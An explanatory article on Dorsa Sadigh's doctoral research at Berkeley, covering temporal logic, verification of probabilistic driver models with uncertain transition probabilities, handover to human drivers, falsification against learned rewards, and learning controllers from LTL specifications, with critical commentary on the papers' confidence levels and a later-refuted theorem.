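# Dorsa Sadigh's doctoral work on formal methods and temporal logic for control

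## Formal methods, control and Sadigh's years at Berkeley

Formal methods is the branch of computer science and engineering concerned with stating a system's requirements mathematically and then proving, usually by computer, that the system meets them. Chip designers use it routinely. It also works on some large pieces of software. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of seL4, a complete operating-system kernel with a mathematically checked guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations.

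Dorsa Sadigh earned her bachelor's degree at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2012 and stayed for a doctorate, which she completed in 2017 with the dissertation *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*. She studied how to get a proof for a car or a drone comparable to one for a kernel. In *Towards a Theory of Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, the abstract of a talk she gave as a doctoral candidate, she argued that machines that share space with people are safety-critical and therefore need provably correct guarantees. These are harder to get for a car than for a kernel, which has well-defined inputs, because a car must deal with other drivers, the weather and the output of its own imperfect sensors, much of it random and some of it unknown.

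### A car on a two-lane road

In a simple example, a car on a two-lane road is observed every 1.2 seconds, and each time it is in the right lane, in the left lane or off the road. In *Data-driven probabilistic modeling and verification of human driver behavior*, Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2014) similarly sorted predicted trajectories into lane keeping, lane changing and drifting. The probabilities below are purely illustrative.

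A **specification** is a precise written requirement on how a system behaves over time. "The car never leaves the road" is a specification if someone has defined what counts as the road.

If nobody steers, a car in either lane stays there with probability 0.90, drifts into the other lane with probability 0.08 and leaves the road with probability 0.02. Once off the road, it stays off. This is a **Markov chain**, a model in which the state changes at random, with probabilities that depend only on the present state.

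**Verification** means proving or computing whether a given model meets a specification. The car stays on the road at each step with probability 0.98, so it is still on the road after ten steps with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. After a hundred steps, or two minutes of driving, the probability is about 0.13, and it tends to zero as the drive goes on. The chain therefore meets the requirement "stay on the road for ten steps with probability at least 0.8" but fails the requirement "never leave the road".

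The car now has a controller that can choose among three actions. It can coast, with the probabilities just given. It can steer for the centre of its lane, which keeps the car there with certainty. Or it can cross, which moves the car into the other lane with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it where it was. The model is now a **Markov decision process** (MDP), in which the chosen action affects the probabilities of the next state. A **policy** is a rule for choosing an action based on the state or the history so far. Fixing the policy removes the choices, so the MDP behaves as a Markov chain again and the verification methods apply to it.

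**Controller synthesis** instead starts from the specification and computes a controller, here a policy, under which the model meets it. If the car must never leave the road, the policy "always steer for the centre" is enough. If the car must also reach the left lane at some point, the policy can be to cross while in the right lane and steer for the centre once in the left. Each attempt to cross fails with probability 0.1, so *n* attempts in a row fail with probability 0.1ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows. The policy therefore meets the requirement "with probability one", meaning that an endless series of failures is conceivable but has probability zero.

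Some requirements can be met only by a controller that keeps track of past states. Suppose a car must visit the left lane and then settle permanently in the right lane. When the car is in the right lane, the controller must cross to the left if the car has not yet made the visit, and steer for the centre if it has. The car's current position does not show whether it has made the visit. For this reason, *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) defines a policy as a function from the whole sequence of states so far to an action.

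### Always, eventually, next and until

Requirements written in English are too imprecise to use in a proof. **Linear temporal logic** (LTL) is a language for stating requirements on infinite sequences of discrete steps. Its formulas start from atomic propositions, which are true or false of a state, such as "road" (the car is on the road) or "left" (the car is in the left lane). Boolean operators such as "and" and "not" combine these propositions, and temporal operators specify when they must hold. Four temporal operators, and two combinations of them, recur throughout Sadigh's work.

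| Formula | Reading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G φ | always φ | G road: the car never leaves the road. |
| F φ | eventually φ | F left: the car reaches the left lane at some point. |
| X φ | φ at the next step | X right: one step from now the car is in the right lane. |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | right U clear: the car keeps to the right lane until the left lane is clear. |
| GF φ | infinitely often φ | GF left: however long the car has driven, it will be in the left lane again. |
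| FG φ | eventually always φ | FG right: from some step onward the car stays in the right lane. |

GF and FG are easy to confuse. A car that changes lanes at every step satisfies both GF left and GF right, because it keeps returning to each lane, but it satisfies neither FG left nor FG right. In her dissertation, Sadigh calls GF a surveillance property, as when a robot must keep returning to a place, and FG a stability property. Operators can also be nested within larger formulas. For example, G(obstacle → F left) requires that every time an obstacle appears, the car is in the left lane then or at some later step.

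A formula such as G road is a safety property, so a finite stretch of driving can violate it. No finite stretch can violate F left, a liveness property, because the car might still change lanes later. LTL sets no deadline, so a car satisfies F left however late it reaches the left lane. LTL also cannot express how likely an event is. Sadigh's driver model therefore needed a temporal logic with bounds on probability, and her work on drones needed one with time limits and real-valued signals.

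### What the proof is about

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe verification as a procedure that takes a model *S* of the system, a model *E* of its environment and a property Φ, and outputs yes or no. A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, an execution in which the system violates Φ. In the lane example, *S* is the policy, *E* is the list of probabilities and Φ is the formula. A "yes" is a theorem about *S* and *E*, so it applies to an actual road only as far as *E* describes that road correctly.

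Suppose the true chance of drifting off the road is 0.03 per step instead of the model's 0.02. The theorem that the coasting car stays on the road for ten steps with probability at least 0.8 still holds in the model, but the real car's probability is 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74. Leaving a possibility out of the model can do more harm than getting a number wrong. If ice can carry the car off the road while it steers for the centre, the policy that satisfied G road with certainty in the model does not do so in reality, and no further computation on that model would show this.

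One classical approach is to assume the worst about the environment. In reactive synthesis, which Sadigh traces to a problem posed by the logician Alonzo Church, the controller and its environment are the two players of a game. The algorithm looks for a controller strategy that satisfies the formula whatever the environment does, so the guarantee requires no probabilities. If no such strategy exists, the algorithm can extract a counterstrategy, a plan by which the environment forces a violation.

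Planning for the worst case suits traffic poorly. If the model allows another driver to do anything physically possible, that driver may swerve into the car at any moment, and the controller has no winning strategy. Seshia and colleagues expect such permissive models to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice. Sadigh and Kapoor (2015), in *Safe Control under Uncertainty*, likewise reject planning for the worst-case environment as too conservative. A controller that uses probabilities can give little weight to very rare events, but this requires knowing the probabilities, or at least how far off they might be.

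### Three papers and a dissertation

Sadigh worked on this problem in three papers, each of which locates the uncertainty in a different part of the model.

The driver model came first, at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence on March 24–26, 2014. Sadigh worked on it with eight other Berkeley researchers: Katherine Driggs-Campbell, Alberto Puggelli, Wenchao Li, Victor Shia, Ruzena Bajcsy, Alberto Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, Shankar Sastry and Sanjit Seshia. They estimated transition probabilities from driving data and, because estimates can be wrong, let the probabilities range over a set.

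Sadigh wrote the second paper with Eric Kim, Samuel Coogan, Sastry and Seshia, and they posted it in September 2014. In it, the transition probabilities may be entirely unknown at the start, and the controller learns them as it learns to satisfy an LTL formula. *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2020), a later work on the same problem, cites Sadigh's paper as part of the 53rd IEEE Conference on Decision and Control, held in December 2014.

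The third paper came out of Microsoft Research in Redmond, where Sadigh spent the summer of 2014 and worked with Ashish Kapoor. They posted a first version in October 2015 and published *Safe Control under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (Sadigh and Kapoor, 2016) at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in June 2016. The paper deals with uncertainty in the requirement itself. "Avoid the obstacle" is not a fixed condition when a learned classifier is estimating the obstacle's position, so their logic, PrSTL, puts random variables into the condition and requires it to hold with a set probability.

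Only the third paper became a chapter of the dissertation, which Seshia and Sastry supervised. In the dissertation's first part, "Interaction-Aware Control", Sadigh models a human driver as approximately maximizing a reward, a numerical score for how well the drive is going, and learns that reward from demonstrations. The automated car then takes the driver's reaction into account when it plans. For example, it may nudge into a lane to find out whether the other driver is paying attention, then complete the merge or retreat accordingly. In another chapter, Sadigh learns rewards by asking people which of two trajectories they prefer. In the last chapter of this part, she looks for the model's failures by searching for human actions close to the learned behaviour that would still lead to a collision.

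The work on temporal logic is in the second part, "Safe Control". Chapter 7 synthesizes a controller from an LTL specification for a car that a human can take over. The controller prompts the person to take over only when necessary, and early enough for them to react. Chapter 8 replaces chapter 7's discrete states with continuous motion in an adversarial environment. Chapter 9 covers PrSTL. The table of contents lists no chapter on the driver model or on learning from LTL. The bibliography includes the driver model paper but omits the LTL-learning paper, although chapter 2 repeats the latter's definitions of the temporal operators almost word for word.

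Chapter 10 deals with specifications that no controller can meet. Its algorithm finds the conflicting requirements and proposes changes to the specification to resolve the conflict. In one simulation, a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) cannot reach its target within its limits on height and roll. The algorithm raises the upper limit on the drone's vertical position from 0 to 1.58. Sadigh points out that this margin is much larger than the drone uses, and that a designer can forbid changes to the limit if it represents a rigid obstacle. Otherwise, the controller could provably satisfy the revised specification and still let the drone fly into the obstacle.

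### Sadigh's views on safety

The dissertation opens by objecting to how engineers usually model people. "Humans are not simply a disturbance that needs to be avoided," Sadigh writes, but intelligent agents with approximately rational strategies who react to what the machine does. A car that treats people as moving obstacles will wait indefinitely for a gap that another driver would have opened for it. It will also mispredict people's movements because it ignores its own effect on them.

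Some of Sadigh's own work is open to the same criticism. Her dissertation's examples of simplistic driver models include a paper she co-wrote on synthesis from signal temporal logic, which treats other drivers as bounded disturbances, and the PrSTL paper, which assumes they continue at the same velocity. The criticism applies less clearly to the 2014 driver model, which predicts the behavior of the car's own driver based on the road ahead and the driver's attention. But it describes the driver as a random process with no aims.

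In the closing chapter, under the heading "Challenges in Safe and Interactive AI", Sadigh concedes that people do not act like agents who optimize a rational reward in extreme events such as car accidents. This limitation is serious because a safety guarantee is supposed to rule out accidents. She suggests turning to behavioural economics for better models. She also argues that the quality of the miles an automated car has driven matters more than their number, and calls for methods that automatically generate rare, dangerous test cases.

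Much of that chapter draws on *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, which Sadigh wrote with her two supervisors. They released it in July 2016 and revised it in October 2017. A later version, *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2022. The paper's goal is AI systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances that they meet mathematical requirements. The 2016 version lists five obstacles: modelling the environment, writing the specification, modelling a system that learns, generating training and test data, and making the computations scale.

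Nobody knows how to specify formally what it means for a camera system to recognize a pedestrian, so Seshia and colleagues propose leaving that component unspecified and stating a requirement on the whole car, such as a minimum distance from every object while it moves. This requirement is easy to write and can be written without reference to machine learning. A proof that the car meets it must still account for the learned component and its errors. They recommend models that explicitly represent uncertainty in learned probabilities, such as the driver model, and logics that can express probabilistic guarantees, such as PrSTL.

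To deal with a faulty environment model, they propose making the proof's assumptions explicit and checking them while the system runs. The designer looks for assumptions *A* about the environment that are sufficient for Φ, and the car monitors *A* as it drives. *A* should ideally be as weak as possible so that it holds in the most situations, but the car must also be able to check it quickly, and a human operator may need to understand it. These requirements can force the designer to settle for a stronger assumption that fails more often. The monitor can report that the guarantee has lapsed, but keeping the car safe after that is a separate problem. In 2017 the three authors considered extracting such assumptions feasible in simple cases but not yet practical. They also wanted environment models to come from data, actively gathered and continually updated, and for human drivers they pointed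 to experiments in driving simulators, beginning with the 2014 paper.

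## Modelling human drivers and verifying the model

A car that can steer or brake for its driver must predict what the driver is about to do in order to decide when to intervene. Sadigh and colleagues, including Driggs-Campbell, built such predictions for each driver from that person's own driving, then checked requirements against them. Driggs-Campbell later co-wrote *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms for Modeling and Predicting Human Driver* (Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2020), which sorts 200 driver models by task. In the survey's terms, the 2014 model does motion prediction, and its verification step does risk estimation, which quantifies how unsafe the coming motion is likely to be.

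### From an hour of driving to 150 clusters

Several subjects drove four courses in CarSim, a commercial car simulator, producing over an hour of training data. A Microsoft Kinect camera tracked their wrists, elbows and shoulders. To distract them, a phone application prompted them to answer a call or a text while driving. The simulator recorded the steering angle every 30 milliseconds.

Sadigh and colleagues described each moment of driving by the road over the next four seconds (its edges and curvature, any obstacles, the car's distance from the lane centre) and the driver's pose over the past two. They grouped the moments with k-means, which sorts data into a chosen number of clusters of similar points. They first formed 50 clusters of road situations, then split each into three by pose, giving 150. Clustering by road first let them compare the same driver on the same kind of road with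 and without a phone in hand.

The model predicts what a driver will do from what that driver did at past moments in the same cluster. It takes the 1.2 seconds of steering that followed each of those moments, a period comparable to human reaction time, and feeds this steering into a simplified model of a car travelling at about 60 miles per hour. This produces a set of possible trajectories.

An hour of driving is not much data for 150 clusters. It contains 3,000 separate windows of 1.2 seconds, an average of 20 per cluster. Overlapping windows yield many more trajectories, but neighbouring ones share most of their steering and add little information. If a driver leaves the road in one window out of fifty, a cluster of 20 independent windows has a two-in-three chance of containing no such case.

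### From trajectories to a road model

Sadigh and colleagues turn a cluster into part of a Markov chain by starting the car in the centre of the right lane and sorting the trajectories by whether they end in the right lane, in the left lane or off the road. The share that ends in each region becomes the probability of that transition. If 80 of 100 trajectories stay in the right lane, 12 end in the left lane and 8 leave the road, the probabilities are 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08.

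Each region on the road then becomes a new state, and they attach another cluster to it from the same driver's library, chosen to fit the next piece of road. Their main example is a two-lane road that runs straight, turns right, turns left and runs straight again. The model for this road has 16 states. Seven are on the road and come in an attentive and a distracted version, seven are off the road, and two mark the end of the manoeuvre, one for each lane. They built the model twice, with and without an obstacle just before the right turn. Some of the first trajectories end in the left lane when the obstacle is there, but they all keep right or drift off the road when it isn't.

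A chain of this kind does not record where in its lane the car was. In the model, a car that ends one step with a wheel on the line is therefore as likely to leave the road in the next step as a car that ends in the middle of the lane. Sadigh and colleagues point out that finer steps would make the model more accurate but lengthen the computation. Finer steps would also leave fewer trajectories for each state, and the researchers had few to begin with.

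### Sets of probabilities

The 0.08 in the example is an estimate from 100 trajectories, and another 100 would give a different figure. A **convex Markov chain** allows for this by giving each state *s* a set *F*ₛ of possible probability distributions over the next state. The set is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. At each step, the chain draws the next state from some distribution *f* in the current state's set, and it may use a different distribution the next time it visits the same state.

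Sadigh and colleagues used two kinds of set. The interval set puts a lower and an upper bound on each probability separately:

*l*(*s′*) ≤ *f*(*s′*) ≤ *u*(*s′*) for every next state *s′*, with Σ *f*(*s′*) = 1.

They computed the bounds from the observed share *p*₀ and a number *CL* between 0 and 1, which they call the confidence level. The lower bound is *CL* × *p*₀ and the upper bound is (2 − *CL*) × *p*₀. A share of 0.10 with *CL* = 0.8 gives the interval [0.08, 0.12].

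The likelihood set instead contains every distribution under which the observed data are reasonably probable:

Σ *h*(*s′*) log *f*(*s′*) ≥ *β*, with *f*(*s′*) ≥ 0 and Σ *f*(*s′*) = 1.

Here *h*(*s′*) is the measured frequency of transitions to *s′*. The sum reaches its maximum, *β*max, when *f* equals the measured frequencies, and a lower *β* allows more distributions. This set excludes combinations in which several probabilities are at their extremes at once, which a separate interval for each probability can allow.

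Uncertainty builds up over successive road segments. Suppose the chance of leaving the road on each of two segments lies in [0.08, 0.12]. The chance of leaving the road at some point over the two segments is then 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.226, in the worst case and 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.08, or about 0.154, in the best case. A model with the single estimate 0.10 would give 0.19.

In 2013, four of the Berkeley group had turned this backward calculation into a general algorithm. In *Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties*, Puggelli, Li and colleagues assign each state a number *x*ₛ, the worst-case probability of eventually leaving the road from there. It is 1 for states off the road and 0 for states from which the car cannot leave the road. For the rest, the algorithm finds the smallest numbers such that *x*ₛ ≥ Σ *f*(*s′*) *x*(*s′*) for every *f* in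 *F*ₛ. Because *F*ₛ is convex and usually has infinitely many members, there are usually infinitely many constraints. The researchers replace these with an equivalent optimization over a few extra variables, known as the dual problem, and a standard solver can then solve the resulting problem in time polynomial in the size of the model.

The algorithm assumes that the errors at different states are unrelated, so it can combine the worst distribution on one bend with the worst on the next even if no real driver fits both. Puggelli and colleagues hoped to relax this assumption to get less pessimistic answers.

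### Probabilistic computation tree logic

**Probabilistic computation tree logic** (PCTL) is a temporal logic with an operator P for stating bounds on the probability of an event. For example, the formula P≤0.2 [true U unsafe] means that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 0.2. The part in brackets is true or false of a path through the model, and may use "next", "until" or "until, within *k* steps". The whole formula is true or false of a state, so it can appear inside a larger formula that has its own probability bound.

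A convex Markov chain satisfies a probability bound only if the bound holds for every distribution in its sets, so the maximum probability must meet an upper bound and the minimum must meet a lower bound. In the two-segment example, the probability of leaving the road lies between 0.154 and 0.226, so both "at most 0.2" and "at least 0.2" fail. The model with the single estimate of 0.10 would have satisfied "at most 0.2".

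Sadigh and colleagues chose PCTL over LTL because they wanted to check properties such as whether a distracted driver's maximum probability of leaving the road exceeds 90%, which no LTL formula can state. This reason is weaker than it looks, because one can also compute the probability that an LTL formula holds, as Sadigh did in her next paper, and none of the properties in the driver paper nests one probability bound inside another. The stronger argument for PCTL is computation time. Puggelli and colleagues note that an existing method for LTL on uncertain models translates the formula into an automaton that can be doubly exponential in the formula's length, while the running time of their own PCTL method is polynomial in that length.

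### Four properties and three subjects

Sadigh and colleagues computed the maximum and minimum probability of four path formulas, using the probabilistic model checker PRISM as the front end. "Attention" stands for either "attentive" or "distracted", and the driver stays in that condition throughout the manoeuvre.

| Property | Path formula | Event |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Attention U Unsafe | The car leaves the road. |
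| P2 | (Attention and not Swerving) U Final | The car reaches the end without swerving. |
| P3 | (Attention and Right Lane) U Final | The car reaches the end without leaving the right lane. |
| P4 | (Attention and not Braking) U Final | The car reaches the end without braking. |

They first compared the kinds of uncertainty for one subject, with *CL* at 95%. The model without uncertainty gave a markedly lower maximum probability of leaving the road and a higher minimum probability of keeping to the right lane. They judged these results too optimistic for assessing a threat. The interval sets gave much more pessimistic results. The results from the likelihood sets were in between, and they used the likelihood sets from then on.

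For every value of *CL* from 60% to 99%, the probability of leaving the road was lower for attentive than for distracted driving. This held for all three subjects, though the size of the gap varied. The obstacle raised the probability of leaving the road for all of them. One subject often ended up in the left lane while the other two mostly kept right, and two braked often while the third rarely did.

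### Whether the model predicts driving

Sadigh and colleagues write in their abstract that the approach "can correctly predict quantitative information about driver behavior", but their experiments don't test this. The verified probabilities come from the recorded trajectories, so a subject who drifted more while texting in the training data gets a higher value for P1. The algorithm correctly computes what the model implies, but Sadigh and colleagues never compare a verified probability with driving kept out of the model. They could do this by having the same subjects drive the road many more times and checking whether the share of runs that leave the road falls inside the computed range.

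A later paper on driver prediction, *DeepTake* (2020), describes a neural network that predicts how a driver will take over from an automated car. Its reported accuracy is 96% for whether the driver intends to take over, 93% for how soon and 83% for how well. These tasks differ from the one in 2014, so the figures don't measure the earlier model's accuracy, for which there is no similar evidence.

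The label "attentive" also implies more than the camera could measure. Sadigh and colleagues labelled drivers "attentive" when their pose suggested both hands were on the wheel, and "distracted" when it suggested phone use. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, distinguishes where a driver looks from whether they understand the situation, intend to step in and are able to steer the car, and argues that these develop at different rates. The 2014 model counts a driver with both hands on the wheel as attentive even if their mind is elsewhere, so the experiments actually compare driving with a phone to driving without one.

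### What "95% confidence" means in the paper

For the likelihood set, Sadigh and colleagues obtain *β* from the confidence level with the formula

*CL* = 1 − *G*(2(*β*max − *β*)),

where *G* is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-squared distribution with *d* degrees of freedom, and *d* = 3 because there are three possible next states. In ordinary statistics, a 95% confidence region is one built by a procedure that captures the true value 95% of the time, which would require *G* = 0.95. In this formula *CL* = 95% makes *G* equal to 0.05. A higher *CL* therefore gives a smaller set, and at *CL* = 100% only the point estimate remains.

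This is not a misprint, since Puggelli and colleagues print the same formula and use it consistently. In their example of a network protocol, classical verification without uncertainty corresponds to *CL* = 1, and the worst-case probability of failure rises up to tenfold as *CL* falls. But the formula reverses normal usage. The driver paper credits the statistics to a 2005 article by Nilim and El Ghaoui. In their earlier conference paper on the method, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, the designer chooses *β* so that the set reaches a desired level of confidence. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) likewise uses a region that contains the unknown parameters with a probability fixed in advance.

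Suppose again that 8 of 100 independent trajectories leave the road, and that *h* means counts. The paper's 95% set then allows probabilities of leaving the road from about 0.065 to 0.097, while a conventional 95% region with the same *d* would allow about 0.025 to 0.177. By the paper's formula, its set has a coverage of about 5%. Three probabilities that sum to one have only two degrees of freedom, so *d* should be 2, which gives the paper's set a coverage of about 16%.

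The sets also fail to reflect the amount of data. The paper gives *β*max as Σ *h* log *h*, which is the maximum only if the *h* are shares that sum to one. In that case the set is as large for 20,000 trajectories as for 20, and *CL* does not correspond to any fixed coverage. Under the interval rule with *CL* = 95%, a share of 0.08 becomes [0.076, 0.084] however much data there is. A share of zero stays zero, so if the simulator never recorded a driver leaving the road in some situation, the driver cannot leave it there in the model. Sadigh and colleagues suggest that a developer can plot P1 against *CL* to judge when the measurements suffice, but neither set supports that use as printed.

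It also weakens the comparison between the two kinds of set, because their "95%" levels are on unrelated scales. With *h* as counts and a share of 0.08, the likelihood set is wider than the interval when there are fewer than about 1,600 trajectories and narrower when there are more. The algorithm still returns the right worst case for whatever set it receives. Using counts, two degrees of freedom and *G* = *CL* would fix the problem and widen the reported ranges wherever data are scarce.

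### Verification with uncertain probabilities since then

Recent research has tied such sets more closely to the data. In a doctoral thesis, Badings (2025) verifies Markov models with uncertain parameters by sampling the parameters. This gives "probably approximately correct" guarantees, meaning that with high probability, the verification result holds for all but a small share of parameter values. The method does not require assumptions about how the parameters are distributed.

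Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, extend verification with intervals to every LTL formula and derive probabilistic guarantees for intervals learned from samples. They show that it matters whether an interval includes zero. If each attempt to change lanes succeeds with a probability in [0.5, 0.9], a car that keeps trying will eventually succeed with probability one. If the interval is [0, 0.9], in the worst case it never succeeds. They call a model stable when every possible transition has a lower bound above zero. In a stable model, the same formulas hold with certainty as in an ordinary MDP. Verifying any other model amounts to solving a game against an adversary.

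Puggelli and colleagues had already assumed stability in 2013, and the driver paper's interval rule ensures it, because any positive share keeps a positive lower bound. The drawback is that events absent from the data remain impossible in the model. Bahmani and colleagues tested their algorithms on models of a drone and a spacecraft with up to 14.9 million transitions, so a road model with 16 states is limited by its data rather than by computation.

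### Handing control back to the driver

In chapter 7 of her dissertation, Sadigh uses a much simpler model of the driver. The car drives itself and calls on a person when it may be about to violate its LTL specification. The person is modelled by one whole number *T*, the number of steps they need to respond, which can differ between drivers.

The method, developed with Wenchao Li, applies when no controller can satisfy the specification against every environment. The synthesis algorithm then produces a counterstrategy, which Sadigh treats as a graph of moves that lead to a violation. She marks the states where failure has become unavoidable and removes all states fewer than *T* steps away from them. The algorithm then finds the set of edges with the lowest total weight whose removal leaves no path from the start to failure. An edge's weight reflects how likely the environment is to go on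 to force a failure and how long the person would have to drive. Each removed edge becomes an assumption that the car can monitor, of the form "in this situation, the environment will not do that next". The car drives itself as long as the assumptions hold and alerts the driver as soon as one fails.

In her example, car A must keep car B in sight, but car C may pull in and block the view. With *T* = 1, the algorithm produces three assumptions about the first move. One is that B will not advance from position 6 to position 8 while C advances from 1 to 5. If B and C make those moves, A alerts its driver at least one step before it can lose sight of B.

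Sadigh proves that the alert comes at least *T* steps before any failure and that the car operates correctly until then. The proof places no condition on what the person does afterwards. For the probabilities in the edge costs, she assumes for simplicity that the environment picks uniformly among its legal moves, instead of using the data-driven probabilities of 2014. The fixed *T* is the weakest part. A driver may take the wheel within *T* steps and still not understand the road ahead. Feng calls the first touch of the controls an incomplete measure of readiness, and lists urgency, the driver's other activity, previous experience and the type of warning among the things that affect it.

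### Searching for the driver who causes a collision

Chapter 6 returns to learned models, this time of other drivers. The car uses a model in which a driver chooses the actions *u* that maximize a learned reward *R*. A driver's true reward *R*† may differ from *R*, but Sadigh assumes the difference is always less than some bound *δ*. She then looks for the worst that such a driver could do, an approach known as falsification. As with the convex Markov chain, the analysis covers a set of models around the learned one.

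She proves that there is no need to search through all possible rewards directly, which would be infeasible. Let *u*\* be the best actions under the learned reward *R*. If the driver prefers *u* under the true reward *R*†, then *R*†(*u*) ≥ *R*†(*u*\*). Replacing *R*† with *R* changes each side by less than *δ*, so *R*(*u*) > *R*(*u*\*) − 2*δ*. Conversely, for any *u* that satisfies this inequality, raising its reward by *δ* and lowering all others by *δ* makes *u* the driver's best choice. The search therefore only has to cover actions whose learned reward is within 2*δ* of the maximum, and it looks among these for those worst for the automated car.

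In simulation, the search found violations once *δ* reached 0.11 for a lane change and 0.025 for an intersection. To find a realistic *δ*, Sadigh asked a person 100 times which of two trajectories they preferred and used the answers to estimate the error in the learned reward. She settled on *δ* = 0.1. At that value, the intersection controller fails and the lane-change controller narrowly passes.

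That pass is weak evidence of safety. Sadigh reports a "confidence level of ε = 0.74", but she defines ε as the tolerated error and the confidence as 1 − ε, so the figure could mean 74% or 26%. Even at 74%, the reward error can exceed the bound in about a quarter of comparisons, while the theorem requires the bound to hold in all of them. She also suspects that the optimizer got stuck in local optima in the intersection case, and a search that gets stuck can miss a collision. Finally, the answers show which trajectories people prefer when asked, and Sadigh acknowledges that they may pursue a different reward when driving.

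## Learning a controller from a linear temporal logic requirement

Unlike the driver model, the method in the December 2014 paper does not need probabilities estimated beforehand. Earlier methods for controlling an MDP from an LTL formula require a known model because they first compute the MDP's end components, sets of states in which a controller can keep the system forever. Sadigh and colleagues instead turned the formula into a reward, so that any reward-maximizing algorithm could synthesize the controller. Many such algorithms come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

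### From a formula to a product MDP

A **deterministic Rabin automaton** is a finite machine that reads an infinite sequence, one step at a time, and accepts it depending on which of the machine's own states recur forever. Its acceptance condition is a list of pairs (*G*ᵢ, *B*ᵢ) of sets of automaton states. If inf(*r*) is the set of states that a run *r* visits infinitely often, the automaton accepts *r* when at least one pair satisfies

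inf(*r*) ∩ *G*ᵢ ≠ ∅ and inf(*r*) ∩ *B*ᵢ = ∅.

Every LTL formula has an automaton that accepts exactly the sequences that satisfy it. To be accepted, a run of the automaton must keep returning to some good state in *G*ᵢ and, after some point, never visit a bad state in *B*ᵢ.

For the car that must visit the left lane and then settle permanently in the right lane, the automaton needs three states: "no visit yet", "visited, now left" and "visited, now right". One pair is enough, with "visited, now right" as the good state and "visited, now left" as the bad one. A car that never changes lanes stays in "no visit yet", which is neither good nor bad, so the automaton rejects the run.

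The **product MDP** pairs each state *s* of the world with a state *q* of the automaton. Action *a* moves the product from (*s*, *q*) to (*s′*, *q′*) with the world's transition probability *P*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), where *q′* is the automaton's next state. The product state records whether the car has made its visit, so the policy can choose an action using only the current product state.

For a given pair, the reward of a product state is

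*W*(*s*, *q*) = *w*_G if *q* is in *G*ᵢ, *w*_B if *q* is in *B*ᵢ, and 0 otherwise,

with *w*_G positive and *w*_B negative. The learner looks for the policy π that maximizes the expected discounted sum

*U*_π = Σ γⁿ *P*_πⁿ *W*, summed over *n* = 0, 1, 2, …

Here *P*_π is the matrix of transition probabilities under π, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A formula with several pairs requires a separate optimization for each pair. The designer then checks each resulting policy by finding the sets of states in which the system can end up staying forever. Every such set must contain a good state and no bad one.

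### Learning probabilities and policy together

The learning algorithm counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state, and uses the observed shares as estimates of *P*. After each step it updates the utility of the state it has just left:

*U*(*s*) ← α *U*(*s*) + (1 − α) [*W*(*s*) + γ max_*a* Σ *P*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) *U*(*s′*)],

where *s* and *s′* are product states and α controls how much of the old value it keeps. Its policy is to take the action with the highest expected utility, apart from the exploratory actions it takes in order to learn.

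The automaton's state does not affect how the road behaves, so all product states with the same world state share one set of counts. A single observed lane change therefore improves the estimates for the "no visit yet" state and both "visited" states.

Learning algorithms of this kind usually run in trials and return the system to its starting state after each one. Live traffic can't be reset this way, so Sadigh and colleagues reset only the automaton. Once the automaton has recorded a safety violation, the learner can't earn a positive reward without a reset. The algorithm therefore resets the automaton after a violation, or after a set time without progress on a liveness requirement. The reset doesn't undo the violation itself, so a real car that explored this way could leave the road during training.

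### The grid and the traffic network

In the first case study, an agent on a 5 by 5 grid must visit regions A and B infinitely often and never enter region C. The agent has four actions, one for each diagonal direction. "Upper right", for example, moves it right with probability 0.4, up with probability 0.4, and nowhere with probability 0.2. The product MDP has 150 states and one pair, with rewards of +500 and −500 and a discount factor of 0.98. The agent moved at random for 600 trials of 200 steps, with the automaton reset after each trial. Sadigh and colleagues report that the algorithm converged to a policy that satisfies the requirement, and they plot a run of 1,000 steps. In some cells, the policy's action depends on the automaton state.

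The second case study has two signalized junctions and four road links on which vehicles queue. Every 15 seconds, each signal gives a green light to one of its two links. Sadigh and colleagues divided the queue lengths into ranges, which gives 80 combinations, and added the last of four possible signal settings, for 320 states. The automaton has 37 states and one pair, so the product has 11,840. The formula makes three demands:

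- Links 1 and 2 eventually always hold at most 30 vehicles each.
- Links 3 and 4 each have a queue of at most 10 vehicles infinitely often.
- Whenever link 2's light turns red, it stays red for at least three steps, so that pedestrians have 45 seconds to cross.

A simple controller that switched the lights every three steps failed because link 2 stayed above 30 vehicles. A controller optimized for an approximate traffic model did much better but still did not meet the formula. After further learning on the true traffic model, this second controller "empirically often" met the formula. Sadigh and colleagues give no success rate and plot one sample run for each controller. The plots show better traffic control, but they cannot establish that the controller satisfies the formula, because no finite run can confirm that a queue will stay short forever.

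### Theorem 1 and its refutation

Theorem 1, the paper's main mathematical claim, applies to formulas that some policy satisfies with probability one. According to the theorem, there are a pair *i*\*, a discount factor γ\* below 1 and a penalty *w*_B\* such that, for every γ ≥ γ\* and *w*_B ≤ *w*_B\*, any algorithm that maximizes *U* for that pair will find such a policy. Sadigh and colleagues also conjectured that when no policy is certain to succeed, the method will find the one most likely to succeed, given suitable rewards. They asked others to prove or disprove this.

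Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) disproved the theorem with two counterexamples in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The conjecture fails too, at least as a general claim, because a policy that succeeds with probability one also maximizes the probability of success.

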